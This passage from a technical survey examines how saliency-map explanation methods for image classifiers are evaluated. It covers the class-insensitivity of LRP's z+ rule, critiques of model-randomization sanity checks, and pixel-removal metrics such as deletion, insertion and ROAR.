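Sixt and colleagues found a related problem in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP is a family of rules, and one of the most common is the $z^+$ rule, also known as LRP-$\alpha_1\beta_0$. It passes the relevance $R_j$ of each unit down to the units that fed it, in proportion to their positive contributions only:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}^+}\,R_j,$$

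where $a_i$ is the activation of the lower unit and $w_{ij}^+$ is the connecting weight, or zero if that weight is negative. For a given image, each layer acts as a matrix $Z_l$ without negative entries. The whole map is a product of these matrices,

$$E(x) = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v,$$

where $v$ selects the class to explain. Only $v$ and the matrices on the right, which belong to the last layers, can carry information about the decision.

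Sixt and colleagues proved that this information fades. Take a sequence of non-negative matrices $A_1, A_2, \dots$ that approaches a limit, and assume that the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles to each other. Then the product approaches a matrix of rank 1:

$$A_1 A_2 A_3 \cdots = \bar{c}\,\gamma^\top.$$

Multiplying a rank-1 matrix by any vector $v$ gives $\bar{c}\,(\gamma^\top v)$. Since $\gamma^\top v$ is a single number, the choice of class can only rescale the fixed pattern $\bar{c}$ or flip its sign. Most software rescales maps before displaying them, which removes any difference in scale.

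Each new matrix mixes the columns of the product so far in non-negative amounts, so every resulting column points somewhere between the original ones. The columns therefore move closer together with every layer, until they all point in the same direction.

A network with two pixels and two classes shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that every layer acts as

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

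Each column adds up to 1, as the $z^+$ rule requires. The map for the first class starts as $(1, 0)$ and the map for the second as $(0, 1)$.

| Layers | First class | Second class | Difference at each pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) | 0.0024 |

Each layer multiplies the difference by 0.3, so after five layers a viewer could not tell which class each of the two maps was meant to explain.

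Negative entries can prevent this. The columns of

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & -0.4 \\ -0.2 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

also add up to 1, but each layer multiplies the difference by 1.6. After five layers, the maps are about $(4.2, -3.2)$ and $(-6.3, 7.3)$, so each class has positive evidence where the other has negative evidence. But the negative entries have to be large enough. In simulations by Sixt and colleagues, matrices with a small negative part still converged.

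Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters more than the limit. The group simulated chains of random non-negative matrices with sizes similar to the layers of VGG-16. After seven multiplications, the columns were identical to within rounding error. Convergence can be slower in convolutional layers because each unit is connected to only a small area. If the filters do not overlap, the columns converge separately at each location, and the choice of class can still brighten or dim whole regions of the map.

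### What happens in trained networks

Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet images. They compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class, and they repeated the cascading randomization of Adebayo and colleagues. They also introduced a more direct measure, called cosine similarity convergence. For this, they started the backward pass from two random vectors instead of a class and measured how closely the results aligned at each layer. A value of 1 means the results point in the same direction, so the starting vector no longer matters.

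Nearly all the methods that alter the backward pass converged to a similarity of at least 0.99. These included LRP with the $z^+$ rule, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation, which use the same rule, as well as PatternAttribution and Guided Backpropagation. The SSIM between the maps for the correct class and a random class was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

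In one example, the group used the $z^+$ rule on VGG-16 to explain the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same image. The two heatmaps looked identical. After the group scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the L1 distance between them, which is based on absolute pixel differences, was 0.000371.

The theorem does not cover every method that failed. Guided Backpropagation applies a ReLU to the backward signal, so its backward pass is not a product of fixed matrices. The argument for PatternAttribution is partly empirical. LRP-$\alpha_2\beta_1$ still converged, although it includes some negative contributions. LRP-$\alpha_5\beta_4$, which includes much larger negative contributions, converged less on VGG-16 but produced noisier maps.

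DeepLIFT was the only modified method that did not converge. It explains the difference between the network's output on the image and on a reference input, and it tracks positive and negative relevance separately. When relevance passes through a negative weight, it changes sign and moves to the other track. Sixt and colleagues built a version without this exchange, and that version converged, as the theory predicts. The experiment is good evidence that the exchange preserves the class information, though it doesn't show that DeepLIFT's attributions are correct.

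Few people noticed that these maps barely depend on the class. Sixt and colleagues point out that users can easily blame the network for a strange map, since nobody knows what the correct map looks like. Common test images also tend to show a single object, so a map that highlights this object looks right for the predicted class, and nobody asks for a map for another class. The problem may not matter much in some applications. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, where local features are predictive and there is little conflicting evidence.

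### Can other LRP rules keep the class?

LRP's developers had acknowledged the weakness before Sixt and colleagues published their theorem. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues wrote in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019) that applying an $\alpha\beta$ rule to the whole network gives visually pleasing maps that do not distinguish well between classes. The basic LRP rule, which keeps negative contributions, instead gives maps that are too complex to read in deep networks. In ReLU networks, this rule is identical to gradient times input.

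Their solution is a composite rule that uses the basic rule, or a slightly stabilized version, in the fully connected layers near the output and an $\alpha\beta$ rule in the convolutional layers. Near the input, it can also use a "flat" rule that spreads relevance evenly. For an image with a cat and a dog, the composite maps for "Tiger Cat" and "Bernese Mountain Dog" highlighted different areas, while the maps from a single rule applied throughout highlighted much the same areas for both.

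Kohlbrenner and colleagues also measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside a box annotators had drawn around the object. They report that the composite rule improved both localization and the distinction between classes. The box measure is weaker evidence of better class distinction on ImageNet, where each image has boxes for only one class, so a map that ignored the class could still score well. Their other dataset, Pascal VOC, is more informative because an image can contain several labeled classes.

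*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, applies a composite rule to a network that estimates people's ages. In the resulting maps, baldness counts as evidence for both the youngest group (0–2) and the oldest (60+), but against the group aged 25–32. A rule that passes on only positive relevance could not show evidence against a class in this way.

Sixt and colleagues also tested the composite rule and found that it only partly solves the problem. On VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, randomizing the network did change the maps, but convergence began once the backward pass reached the convolutional layers. The upper layers could make regions brighter or dimmer but could not change which details stood out within them. Guided Grad-CAM has the same weakness. On ResNet-50, the composite rule did not prevent overall convergence. That network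 has only one fully connected layer, and its last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, so even small filters mix information across most of the image.

Another remedy is to subtract one map from another. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), Gu, Yang and Tresp found that LRP maps did not discriminate between classes. They proposed Contrastive LRP, which subtracts a map for the other classes from the map for the chosen class. They reported better results than with ordinary LRP, though maps for similar classes remained similar. Sixt and colleagues object that subtraction does not remove the convergence. If the two maps are almost identical, the result is their tiny difference, enlarged for display.

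To know whether an LRP map depends on the class, the reader therefore needs to know which rule was used in which layers, and on what network. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of applications in geoscience, describes the composite rule as a suggested best practice. But *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) had listed the older rule, LRP-$\alpha_1\beta_0$, in every hidden layer as an alternative default for computer vision, with the advantage that it has no settings to choose. It remains in use. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) computes relevance for a chosen class with the $z^+$ rule in every layer except the first, which is the kind of calculation where the choice of class may make almost no difference.

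## Are the randomization tests themselves sound?

Mathematical analysis confirms that Guided Backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule depend little on the layers that determine the class, so the case against them no longer rests on the randomization tests alone. For many other methods, the tests are still the main evidence, and several groups have argued that the results can mislead. These critics accept that an explanation has to depend on the model, but they dispute whether a high similarity score shows that a method doesn't, and whether a low score shows that a method is any good.

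### Shared zeros and missing signs

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped develop Integrated Gradients, responded in *A Note About* to the earlier version of the work by Adebayo and colleagues. Integrated Gradients had done poorly in that version. On handwritten digits, its maps kept a rank correlation of nearly 1 with the original maps while the network became random. Sundararajan and Taly blamed Adebayo and colleagues' decisions to take absolute values of the attributions and to include pixels whose attribution is zero for every network.

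With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns zero attribution to every black pixel, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. Two maps with so many zeros in the same places rank most pixels the same way, even if their other values are unrelated.

Sundararajan and Taly demonstrated this with a simulation. A short calculation that is not in their note gives the exact size of the effect. Take two unrelated maps without negative values, in which the same fraction $p$ of the pixels is zero, and scale the ranks to run from 0 to 1. The zeros tie for the lowest ranks, so each gets the average of those ranks, $p/2$. The other pixels spread evenly between $p$ and 1, with an average of $(1+p)/2$. Since the nonzero values are unrelated, the covariance comes only from the gap between the two groups:

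$$\text{cov} = p\left(\frac{p}{2}-\frac12\right)^2 + (1-p)\left(\frac{1+p}{2}-\frac12\right)^2 = \frac{p(1-p)}{4}.$$

The variance of each map's ranks is this amount plus the spread among the nonzero pixels, $(1-p)^3/12$. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the rank correlation:

$$\rho = \frac{3p}{1+p+p^2}.$$

For $p = 0.5$, the result is 0.86, which fits the simulation, where the correlation exceeded 0.8 once half of the positions were zero. For $p = 0.8$, which is about the share of black pixels in MNIST, the result is 0.98. A correlation near 1 on MNIST is therefore almost no evidence of whether the method depends on the network.

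Sundararajan and Taly then left out the black pixels and repeated the comparison on 50 digits. The correlation of absolute values dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized, then leveled off at about 0.4. Some correlation remained because both maps still contain the image as a factor. Multiplying digits by random vectors, without any network, produced maps with a similar average pairwise correlation, 0.424.

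Keeping the signs reduced the correlation to zero even with the black pixels included. In a signed ranking, zeros fall between the negative and positive values, so they no longer form a shared bottom group. Adebayo and colleagues found the same in a later paper, so the two sides no longer disagree about the numbers.

They still disagree about the pictures. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative attributions in separate colors. This reveals parts of an "8" switching from positive to negative during randomization, and whole strokes breaking into disconnected pieces. The sum of the attributions also shrinks because the network's score for the original label collapses, but rescaling each map before display hides this. Sundararajan and Taly concede that nobody yet knows how viewers interpret such differences, and they say they have not shown the method to be trustworthy.

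Their note covers one method on one dataset. Few pixels in a photograph match the baseline exactly, so shared zeros cannot explain why the absolute values also stayed similar for photographs, but the missing signs and the multiplication by the image can. An unsigned Integrated Gradients heatmap is still a poor guide to what a network has learned, but part of the problem is that the display leaves out the signs.

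### Pixels and words

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed Integrated Gradients with and without the multiplication by $(x - \bar{x})$ to measure how much it contributes. Without this factor, the method returns only the average gradient. On an Inception network, the average-gradient maps looked random once the randomization had reached the third layer from the top, and their SSIM with the originals was almost half that of the full method, whose maps still showed the image.

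The group then removed the multiplier from DeepLIFT and several related methods. Without it, DeepLIFT and all the methods that leave the gradient calculation unmodified responded to the weights. This agrees with Sixt and colleagues' finding that DeepLIFT keeps information about the class. The group advises users to compare maps with and without the multiplier to see how much of a map comes from the image.

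The same method gave different results on text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. After randomization, the median cosine similarity between the old and new attributions was close to zero, with or without the multiplier.

The difference comes from how pixels and words enter the network. A gray pixel is a single number, so multiplying a bright pixel by almost any gradient gives a large product. A word is a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and its attribution is the sum of the products over that list. Positive and negative products largely cancel, and the sum keeps no visible structure from the input. Integrated Gradients can therefore fail the test on photographs and pass it on sentences, so a result from one kind of data does not carry over to another.

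### When the object is the right answer for any network

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raise a different problem in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random one both have to rely on it. If a method highlights the digit for both networks, both maps may be right. They suspect that ImageNet has a milder form of the same problem, since most of its photographs show one centered object.

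They express this as a causal graph. The task $T$ determines which images $X$ the researcher uses and also what the trained model $M$ has learned. The image and the model together determine the saliency map $S$:

$$T \to M, \qquad T \to X, \qquad M \to S, \qquad X \to S.$$

The model is therefore connected to the map by a second route, which runs back to the task and through the image ($M \leftarrow T \to X \to S$). In causal inference, such a route can create a misleading association or hide a real effect, and the standard remedy is to make the comparison separately for each value of the common cause. Yona and Greenfeld would compare the trained model $M_t$ with the random model $M'$ on every task $t$ to which the image could belong, and then average:

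$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x).$$

The formal argument is weaker than the practical one. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of the same image, so differences between images could not have affected the comparison. But the formula does imply that replacing the model could have no effect on the maps in one task and a large effect in another, so a single task cannot establish that a method ignores the model in general.

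Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a trained and a random network should rely on different parts of the image:

| Task | What the network has to decide | Guided Backpropagation maps |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, half of them with the bottom half deleted | Whether part of the digit is missing | Clearly different from those of a random network |
| Digits with a rectangle, a circle or nothing added | One network names the shape, another names the digit | Highlight the shape for the first network and the digit for the second |
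| Two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon | The class of the photograph that belongs to the first of two groups of classes | Highlight only the relevant photograph |

In the last task, a random network and a pretrained network with no further training both gave maps that highlighted the two photographs similarly. The plain gradient also passed in the second and third tasks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer it to Guided Backpropagation, and that the requirement may be too weak to distinguish between the methods in use.

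These experiments refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation always gives the same map. But they are small, and they offer only example pictures, without similarity scores. They also don't address the problem with the upper layers. A network trained to identify espressos and ignore baboons may well learn to filter out baboons in its convolutional layers, and Nie and colleagues had shown that Guided Backpropagation reflects what those layers let through. A stricter experiment would have used a network trained to recognize both classes and generated a map for each, the comparison in which Guided Backpropagation did badly for Nie and colleagues.

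### Why noise gets a good score

The tests reward maps that change, and nothing changes more reliably than noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved how well noise does on SSIM. Within one window of two maps $A$ and $B$, the index is a product of two factors,

$$\text{SSIM} = m \cdot \frac{C_2 + 2\,\text{cov}(A,B)}{C_2 + \text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B)}.$$

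The factor $m$ compares the average values of the two maps and always lies between $-1$ and 1. $C_2$ is a small constant that keeps the fraction stable. If the covariance is not negative, the absolute value of the index is smallest when the covariance is zero, and it is then at most

$$\frac{C_2}{C_2 + \text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B)}.$$

For maps that run from 0 to 1, $C_2$ is usually set to $0.0009$. If both variances are 0.05, the bound is $0.0009/0.1009$, or about 0.009. Two patches of independent noise would therefore get almost the best possible score on the test, although they contain no information about the network. The theorem excludes negative covariance, which could bring the score even closer to zero, but this hardly matters because the score for noise is already near zero.

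Changing the measure does not help. Binder and colleagues proved the same for rank correlation. They also considered the average squared difference between maps after scaling each map to a mean square of 1. On this measure, unrelated maps with a mean of zero differ by 2, and the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to that value in their experiments.

Noise can also conceal a real failure. Imagine a method that draws the same edges for every network and adds fresh noise each time. If $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the edges and $\sigma_n^2$ the variance of the noise, the correlation between two such maps is

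$$\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_e^2 + \sigma_n^2}.$$

If the noise variance is nine times the edge variance, the correlation is 0.1, and SSIM is about as low if the windows have equal means. The method would seem to pass the test easily even though the weights don't affect its maps.

This matters for the gradient because gradients in deep ReLU networks vary from pixel to pixel much like noise, so some of the gradient's good results may come from this variation. To estimate how much, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, averaged each method's maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing the trained network with the randomized one. SSIM rose strongly for the gradient and SmoothGrad, as Binder and colleagues would predict, but barely changed for Guided Backpropagation and LRP with the $z^+$ rule.

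Removing noise this way closed only about a tenth of the largest gap between any two methods, which shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Some noise may have survived the averaging, although the results changed little when the group used up to 300 copies. The objection is right in principle, but noise does not account for most of the difference between the methods in these experiments.

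### What randomization leaves in place

Adebayo and colleagues motivated their test with the linear function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its gradient consists of the weights themselves, so any change in the weights changes the explanation. Deep networks are different because randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower ones in working order. Binder and colleagues write such a network as

$$f(x, \theta_R) = g(\phi(x), \theta_R),$$

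where $\phi$ stands for the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and $g$ for the upper layers with random weights $\theta_R$. If $\phi$ does not respond to some pixel, then $f$ cannot respond to it either, whatever $g$ does. A faithful map has to give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomization.

This limits how far a faithful map can change, and the formula for shared zeros gives a rough estimate of the limit. If the lower layers ignored 30% of the pixels, two maps of absolute values would have a rank correlation of about 0.65 even if their values at the other pixels were unrelated. Real layers seldom ignore a pixel altogether, so the figure is only an illustration.

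To look for the effect in VGG-16, Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers, randomized the rest with five different seeds and computed LRP maps. Both before and after randomization, the maps highlighted faces, the outline of a fish and a golfer's flagstick, while a lake, some grass and areas of skin stayed irrelevant. Maps that explained only the activations at layer 12 showed a related pattern, which suggests that the lower layers had already determined much of the pattern.

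Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. Suppose that a unit receives two equally large groups of inputs, and every input in the first group is at least ten times as strong as any in the second. Random weights with a mean of zero might favor the weaker group, but they would have to favor it heavily. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the theorem by Binder and colleagues puts the probability that the second group contributes more at

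$$\frac12 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(10) \approx 0.03$$

or less. They estimated such probabilities from the activations of three trained networks on 1,000 ImageNet images and found them to be low. A region with strong activations will therefore probably remain prominent in the map, though the signs within it may change.

Skip connections preserve even more. In a ResNet, each block adds its result to a copy of its input, and the copy passes through no weights. Randomizing the weights inside the block leaves the copy intact, so close to a given image the network behaves roughly like a sum,

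$$\hat f(x;\theta_R) = A(x;\theta_R) + B(x),$$

in which only $A$ depends on the random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits stayed clearly correlated with their earlier values. After they had done this to a convolutional layer in the last block, the LRP map for the true class also looked much the same. The part of the map that came through the skip connection had hardly changed, while the smaller part that came through the weights had changed a great deal. A map that looked entirely new would have misrepresented a network that still gave similar outputs.

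The argument from skip connections applies to independent randomization, whereas cascading randomization makes the class scores arbitrary at the first step. A faithful map may still highlight the same regions, but the features it marks as counting for or against the class should change. Binder and colleagues say that the test is most misleading with absolute values and that researchers should compare signed ones. Their argument is a reason to accept some similarity after randomization, but not to accept a method whose maps for "cat" and "dog" are the same in an intact network.

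### A reversed ranking

Binder and colleagues began this work because two kinds of test had ranked the same methods in opposite orders. They used ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, again with 1,000 ImageNet images. In the randomization test, maps from the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients changed more than those from Guided Backpropagation, so these three methods ranked higher. In an occlusion test, the group then blurred the 30 patches that each map scored highest and recorded how far the network's prediction fell. On this test, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the three gradient methods.

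They treat this reversal as a reason to distrust rankings based on randomization. They add that nobody would deploy a partly random network, so it is unclear how the score relates to a well-trained one. Occlusion at least tests the trained network, although they acknowledge that it creates unnatural images and that its results depend on how the researcher alters the image.

The two results are compatible because occlusion tests whether the highlighted regions matter to the prediction, while randomization tests whether the map depends on the weights. In a photograph of a single object, blurring the object's edges will lower the score for the predicted class, even if the method would have marked the same edges for any other class. Guided Backpropagation can therefore find important regions and still be unable to explain why the network chose one class over another.

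Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the similarity score only to detect whether randomization affects a map at all, not to rank methods that pass. They called the test "often overestimated" in the first version of their paper. In the version published a year later, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) warn more mildly that the test can be overinterpreted if researchers make it their primary criterion.

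### Repaired versions of the test

To repair the test, Binder and colleagues suggest comparing maps only on the pixels to which the lower layers respond. They also suggest removing the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. Both changes follow from their analysis, but they admit that the details would depend on the network's architecture, so the test would no longer be universal.

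Hedström and colleagues developed two versions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) that work on any network and added them to Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations. One of them, Smooth MPRT, is the averaging procedure described above. It requires about 50 times as much computation for each comparison and changes what the test measures. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image in the same way, so applying Smooth MPRT to the gradient in effect tests SmoothGrad.

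Efficient MPRT abandons the comparison between maps. It sorts the attributions of one map into $B$ bins by value, takes the share $p_i$ of pixels in each bin and computes the entropy,

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i,$$

which is low if most pixels have similar values and high if the values are spread evenly. The score is the relative increase in entropy when the whole network becomes random:

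$$\hat q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ the map from the random network. Suppose that there are four bins, and the original map has 70% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in each of the others. Its entropy is 0.94. If the random network spreads the pixels evenly, the entropy rises to 1.39, and the score is 0.47. A method that returns pure noise for both networks gets a score near zero, which corrects the flaw that Binder and colleagues had found.

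The new score is also flawed, because entropy does not depend on where the pixels are. If randomization moved the highlighted area from a dog to the sky but left the distribution of values unchanged, the score would be zero, the same as for an unchanged map. In some experimental settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or one of the LRP rules also ranked below random attributions, though by small margins.

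Hedström and colleagues checked whether the repairs make the test more reliable by disturbing the images and the networks. A reliable test should give stable results under slight disturbances and different results under severe ones. They combined these criteria into a score with a maximum of 1 and compared the three versions in 16 settings. The efficient version scored highest in nine and the smooth version in seven, so the original never came first. But the best scores were only about 0.55 to 0.74, and on ImageNet the better repair never beat the original by more than about 0.05.

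The rankings of the saliency methods changed considerably between versions of the test. Under the efficient version, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original result. No method was consistently best across datasets and networks. Every method's maps changed to some degree, so all the methods passed by the yes-or-no standard that Binder and colleagues recommend.

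That standard is too lenient if any change anywhere in the map counts as a pass. Guided Backpropagation passes even though its maps barely depend on the layers that determine the class. Randomizing from the bottom up, which Binder and colleagues consider promising and Hedström and colleagues adopt, has the same weakness. Once the first layer is random, every later layer receives scrambled input, so a change in the map no longer shows whether the method uses the top layers. To test that, a researcher still has to randomize the top layers alone and compare signed maps, while allowing for the similarity that the intact lower layers produce.

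### How researchers use the test now

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest explanation method should satisfy. But people can apply such a condition loosely. In discussing the original pictures, the book says that SmoothGrad "passes the check", although it also notes that SmoothGrad's map for the random network resembles a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

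Recent papers mostly use the test as a check on a single method. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* takes low correlations with the original maps as evidence that its maps depend on the model, but does not use the scores to rank its method against others. *FedXCrop* uses the test to qualify its results rather than to rank methods.

*Hidden Monotonicity* uses six scores for faithfulness, localization and robustness in its main comparison of methods on VGG16, and none of them involves randomization. SplitLRP, one of its new methods, ranks first for robustness, meaning that its maps change least when the image changes slightly. This score does not measure whether the maps depend on the network's weights.

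## Does removing the highlighted pixels show that a map is right?

Randomization can show that a map depends on the network's weights, but not that the highlighted pixels matter to the prediction. Researchers can check this by removing those pixels and running the network again. If the map is right, the score for the predicted class should fall quickly. Several widely used automatic metrics are based on this test. They differ in what replaces the removed pixels, the order of removal and whether researchers retrain the network, and these choices can determine which saliency method ranks highest.

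### Pixel flipping, deletion and insertion

Bach and colleagues, who introduced LRP, worked with black-and-white images, where removing a pixel simply meant flipping it. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the procedure to color photographs. They divided each image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and replaced the squares with random colors, starting with the one that the map scored highest. After each step, they recorded the network's score $f$ for the predicted class. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is

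$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle,$$

where $L$ is the number of steps and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. Suppose that the score for one image starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The drops are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, so the AOPC is 0.425. A higher value is better.

Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares, about 16% of each image, and also replaced squares in random order as a control. LRP did best on all three datasets. On one, the gradient did worse than the random order. The classifier used for that dataset had been trained on a different collection of photographs, and the group suspected that its gradients were unreliable on unfamiliar images.

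*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the deletion and insertion scores. Deletion sets the most important pixels to a constant value, a few at a time, and plots the probability of the class against the fraction removed. A small area under this curve is good. Insertion starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the most important pixels first, so a large area is good. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that doesn't rely on human annotations, since a map that correctly highlights the background would score badly against boxes drawn around objects.

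Their own method, RISE, covers random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class's probability high. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the results were:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

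RISE did best on both scores, but it may have had an advantage over Grad-CAM because it builds its maps by hiding parts of the image and recording the probability, which is similar to how the scores are computed.

The two scores also favor different kinds of maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which introduced a rival to RISE, found that sharper maps score better on deletion and more spread-out maps score better on insertion. This would explain why RISE does so well on insertion and its rival on deletion.

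### Lost evidence or a damaged image?

Replacing the highlighted pixels with gray produces an image unlike any the network was trained on, so the class's probability may fall because the image is strange, even if the missing pixels held no evidence for that class. The replacement can also add false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier might label an oval region on a plain background as a balloon.

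They chose a blurred background for insertion partly for this reason. They did not use blur for deletion, because a good classifier can often infer the missing details from what is left. For deletion, they write, "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible." But a map could score well on deletion by selecting pixels whose removal creates a misleading shape, even if those pixels were not the classifier's evidence.

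Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect of damage can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. But when they trained new networks on images damaged in the same way, accuracy reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was still there, but the original network could not use it.

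### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues built this retraining step into a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average color.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

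If the map found the important pixels, the new network should do badly. The group compared 18 ways of ranking pixels on three datasets and trained five networks for each setting to average out chance differences. The table gives the percentage accuracy after 90% of the pixels were removed.

| How the pixels were ranked | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.7 | 84.5 | 76.7 |
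| At random | 38.1 | 68.4 | 63.5 |
| Edge detector | 44.3 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 | 66.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 59.8 | 75.7 | 70.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on the gradient | 12.4 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| VarGrad, on the gradient | 9.2 | 15.7 | 10.4 |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random choice. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better. On Birdsnap, a dataset of bird species, removing the 90% of pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad applied to the gradient left accuracy at 65.0%, almost as high as with the full images. The only two variants that clearly beat random choice were SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance instead of their average.

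The paper states that the three basic methods did worse than random choice at every level of removal, but its figures show that Guided Backpropagation did slightly better on Birdsnap and Food 101 with only 10% of the pixels removed.

The poor results in the table also depend partly on how Hooker and colleagues turned the maps into rankings. They ranked pixels by their signed attributions, so the strongest evidence against a class came last. When they squared the attributions first, which ranks pixels by absolute size, the three basic methods did slightly better than random choice.

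### Redundant features and a different network

Deletion tests can misjudge redundant features even when the damage to the image does not affect the result. Suppose $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, both features equal 1, and removing a feature sets it to 0. Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so a test that removes one feature at a time would score both as irrelevant, although removing both lowers the output to 0.

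Removing features cumulatively helps, but only in one direction. Add a third feature, $x_3$, which the function ignores, and compare two rankings:

| Ranking | Output as features are removed | Output as features are inserted |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |

Deletion correctly rates the first ranking as better. Insertion gives the rankings equal scores because $x_1$ alone is enough to restore the output, so it doesn't detect the error of placing $x_3$ above $x_2$.

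Retraining makes it harder to judge a map when features are redundant. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the training data, and that the original network uses only $x_1$. A faithful map highlights $x_1$ and gives $x_2$ a score of zero. ROAR removes $x_1$ and trains a new network, which learns to use $x_2$ instead and is just as accurate, so the faithful map would appear to have highlighted a useless feature.

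Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR evaluates a different model from the one that produced the maps. They argue that if features are redundant, accuracy will drop sharply once all of them are removed, so they test several levels of removal. But in this example the map correctly marks $x_2$ as irrelevant to the original network, so $x_2$ may not be among the next features removed.

ROAR's developers also used artificial data to show the difference between the original model and retrained ones. They generated 16 features, only four of which carried a signal about the label, and added shared noise much stronger than the signal. They then removed the 12 features without a signal first, which they considered the worst possible order. The original linear model quickly lost accuracy, while retrained models lost none until features with a signal were removed. The developers counted this as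 a success for ROAR.

However, a linear model fitted to such data also gives weight to the other 12 features, because it can use them to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. The original model relied on those features, but the retrained models could cancel the noise using only the four that remained. ROAR correctly found which features the task requires, but these differ from the features the original model used. *GANMEX* (2020) draws a similar distinction, describing ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset.

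### How the removed pixels can reveal the label

A retrained network can also learn from the position of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out. Rong, Leemann and colleagues give a simple example in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so ROAR cuts the object out. The retrained network only has to detect which side the hole is on, so its accuracy stays high, and a map that locates the object better gets a worse score.

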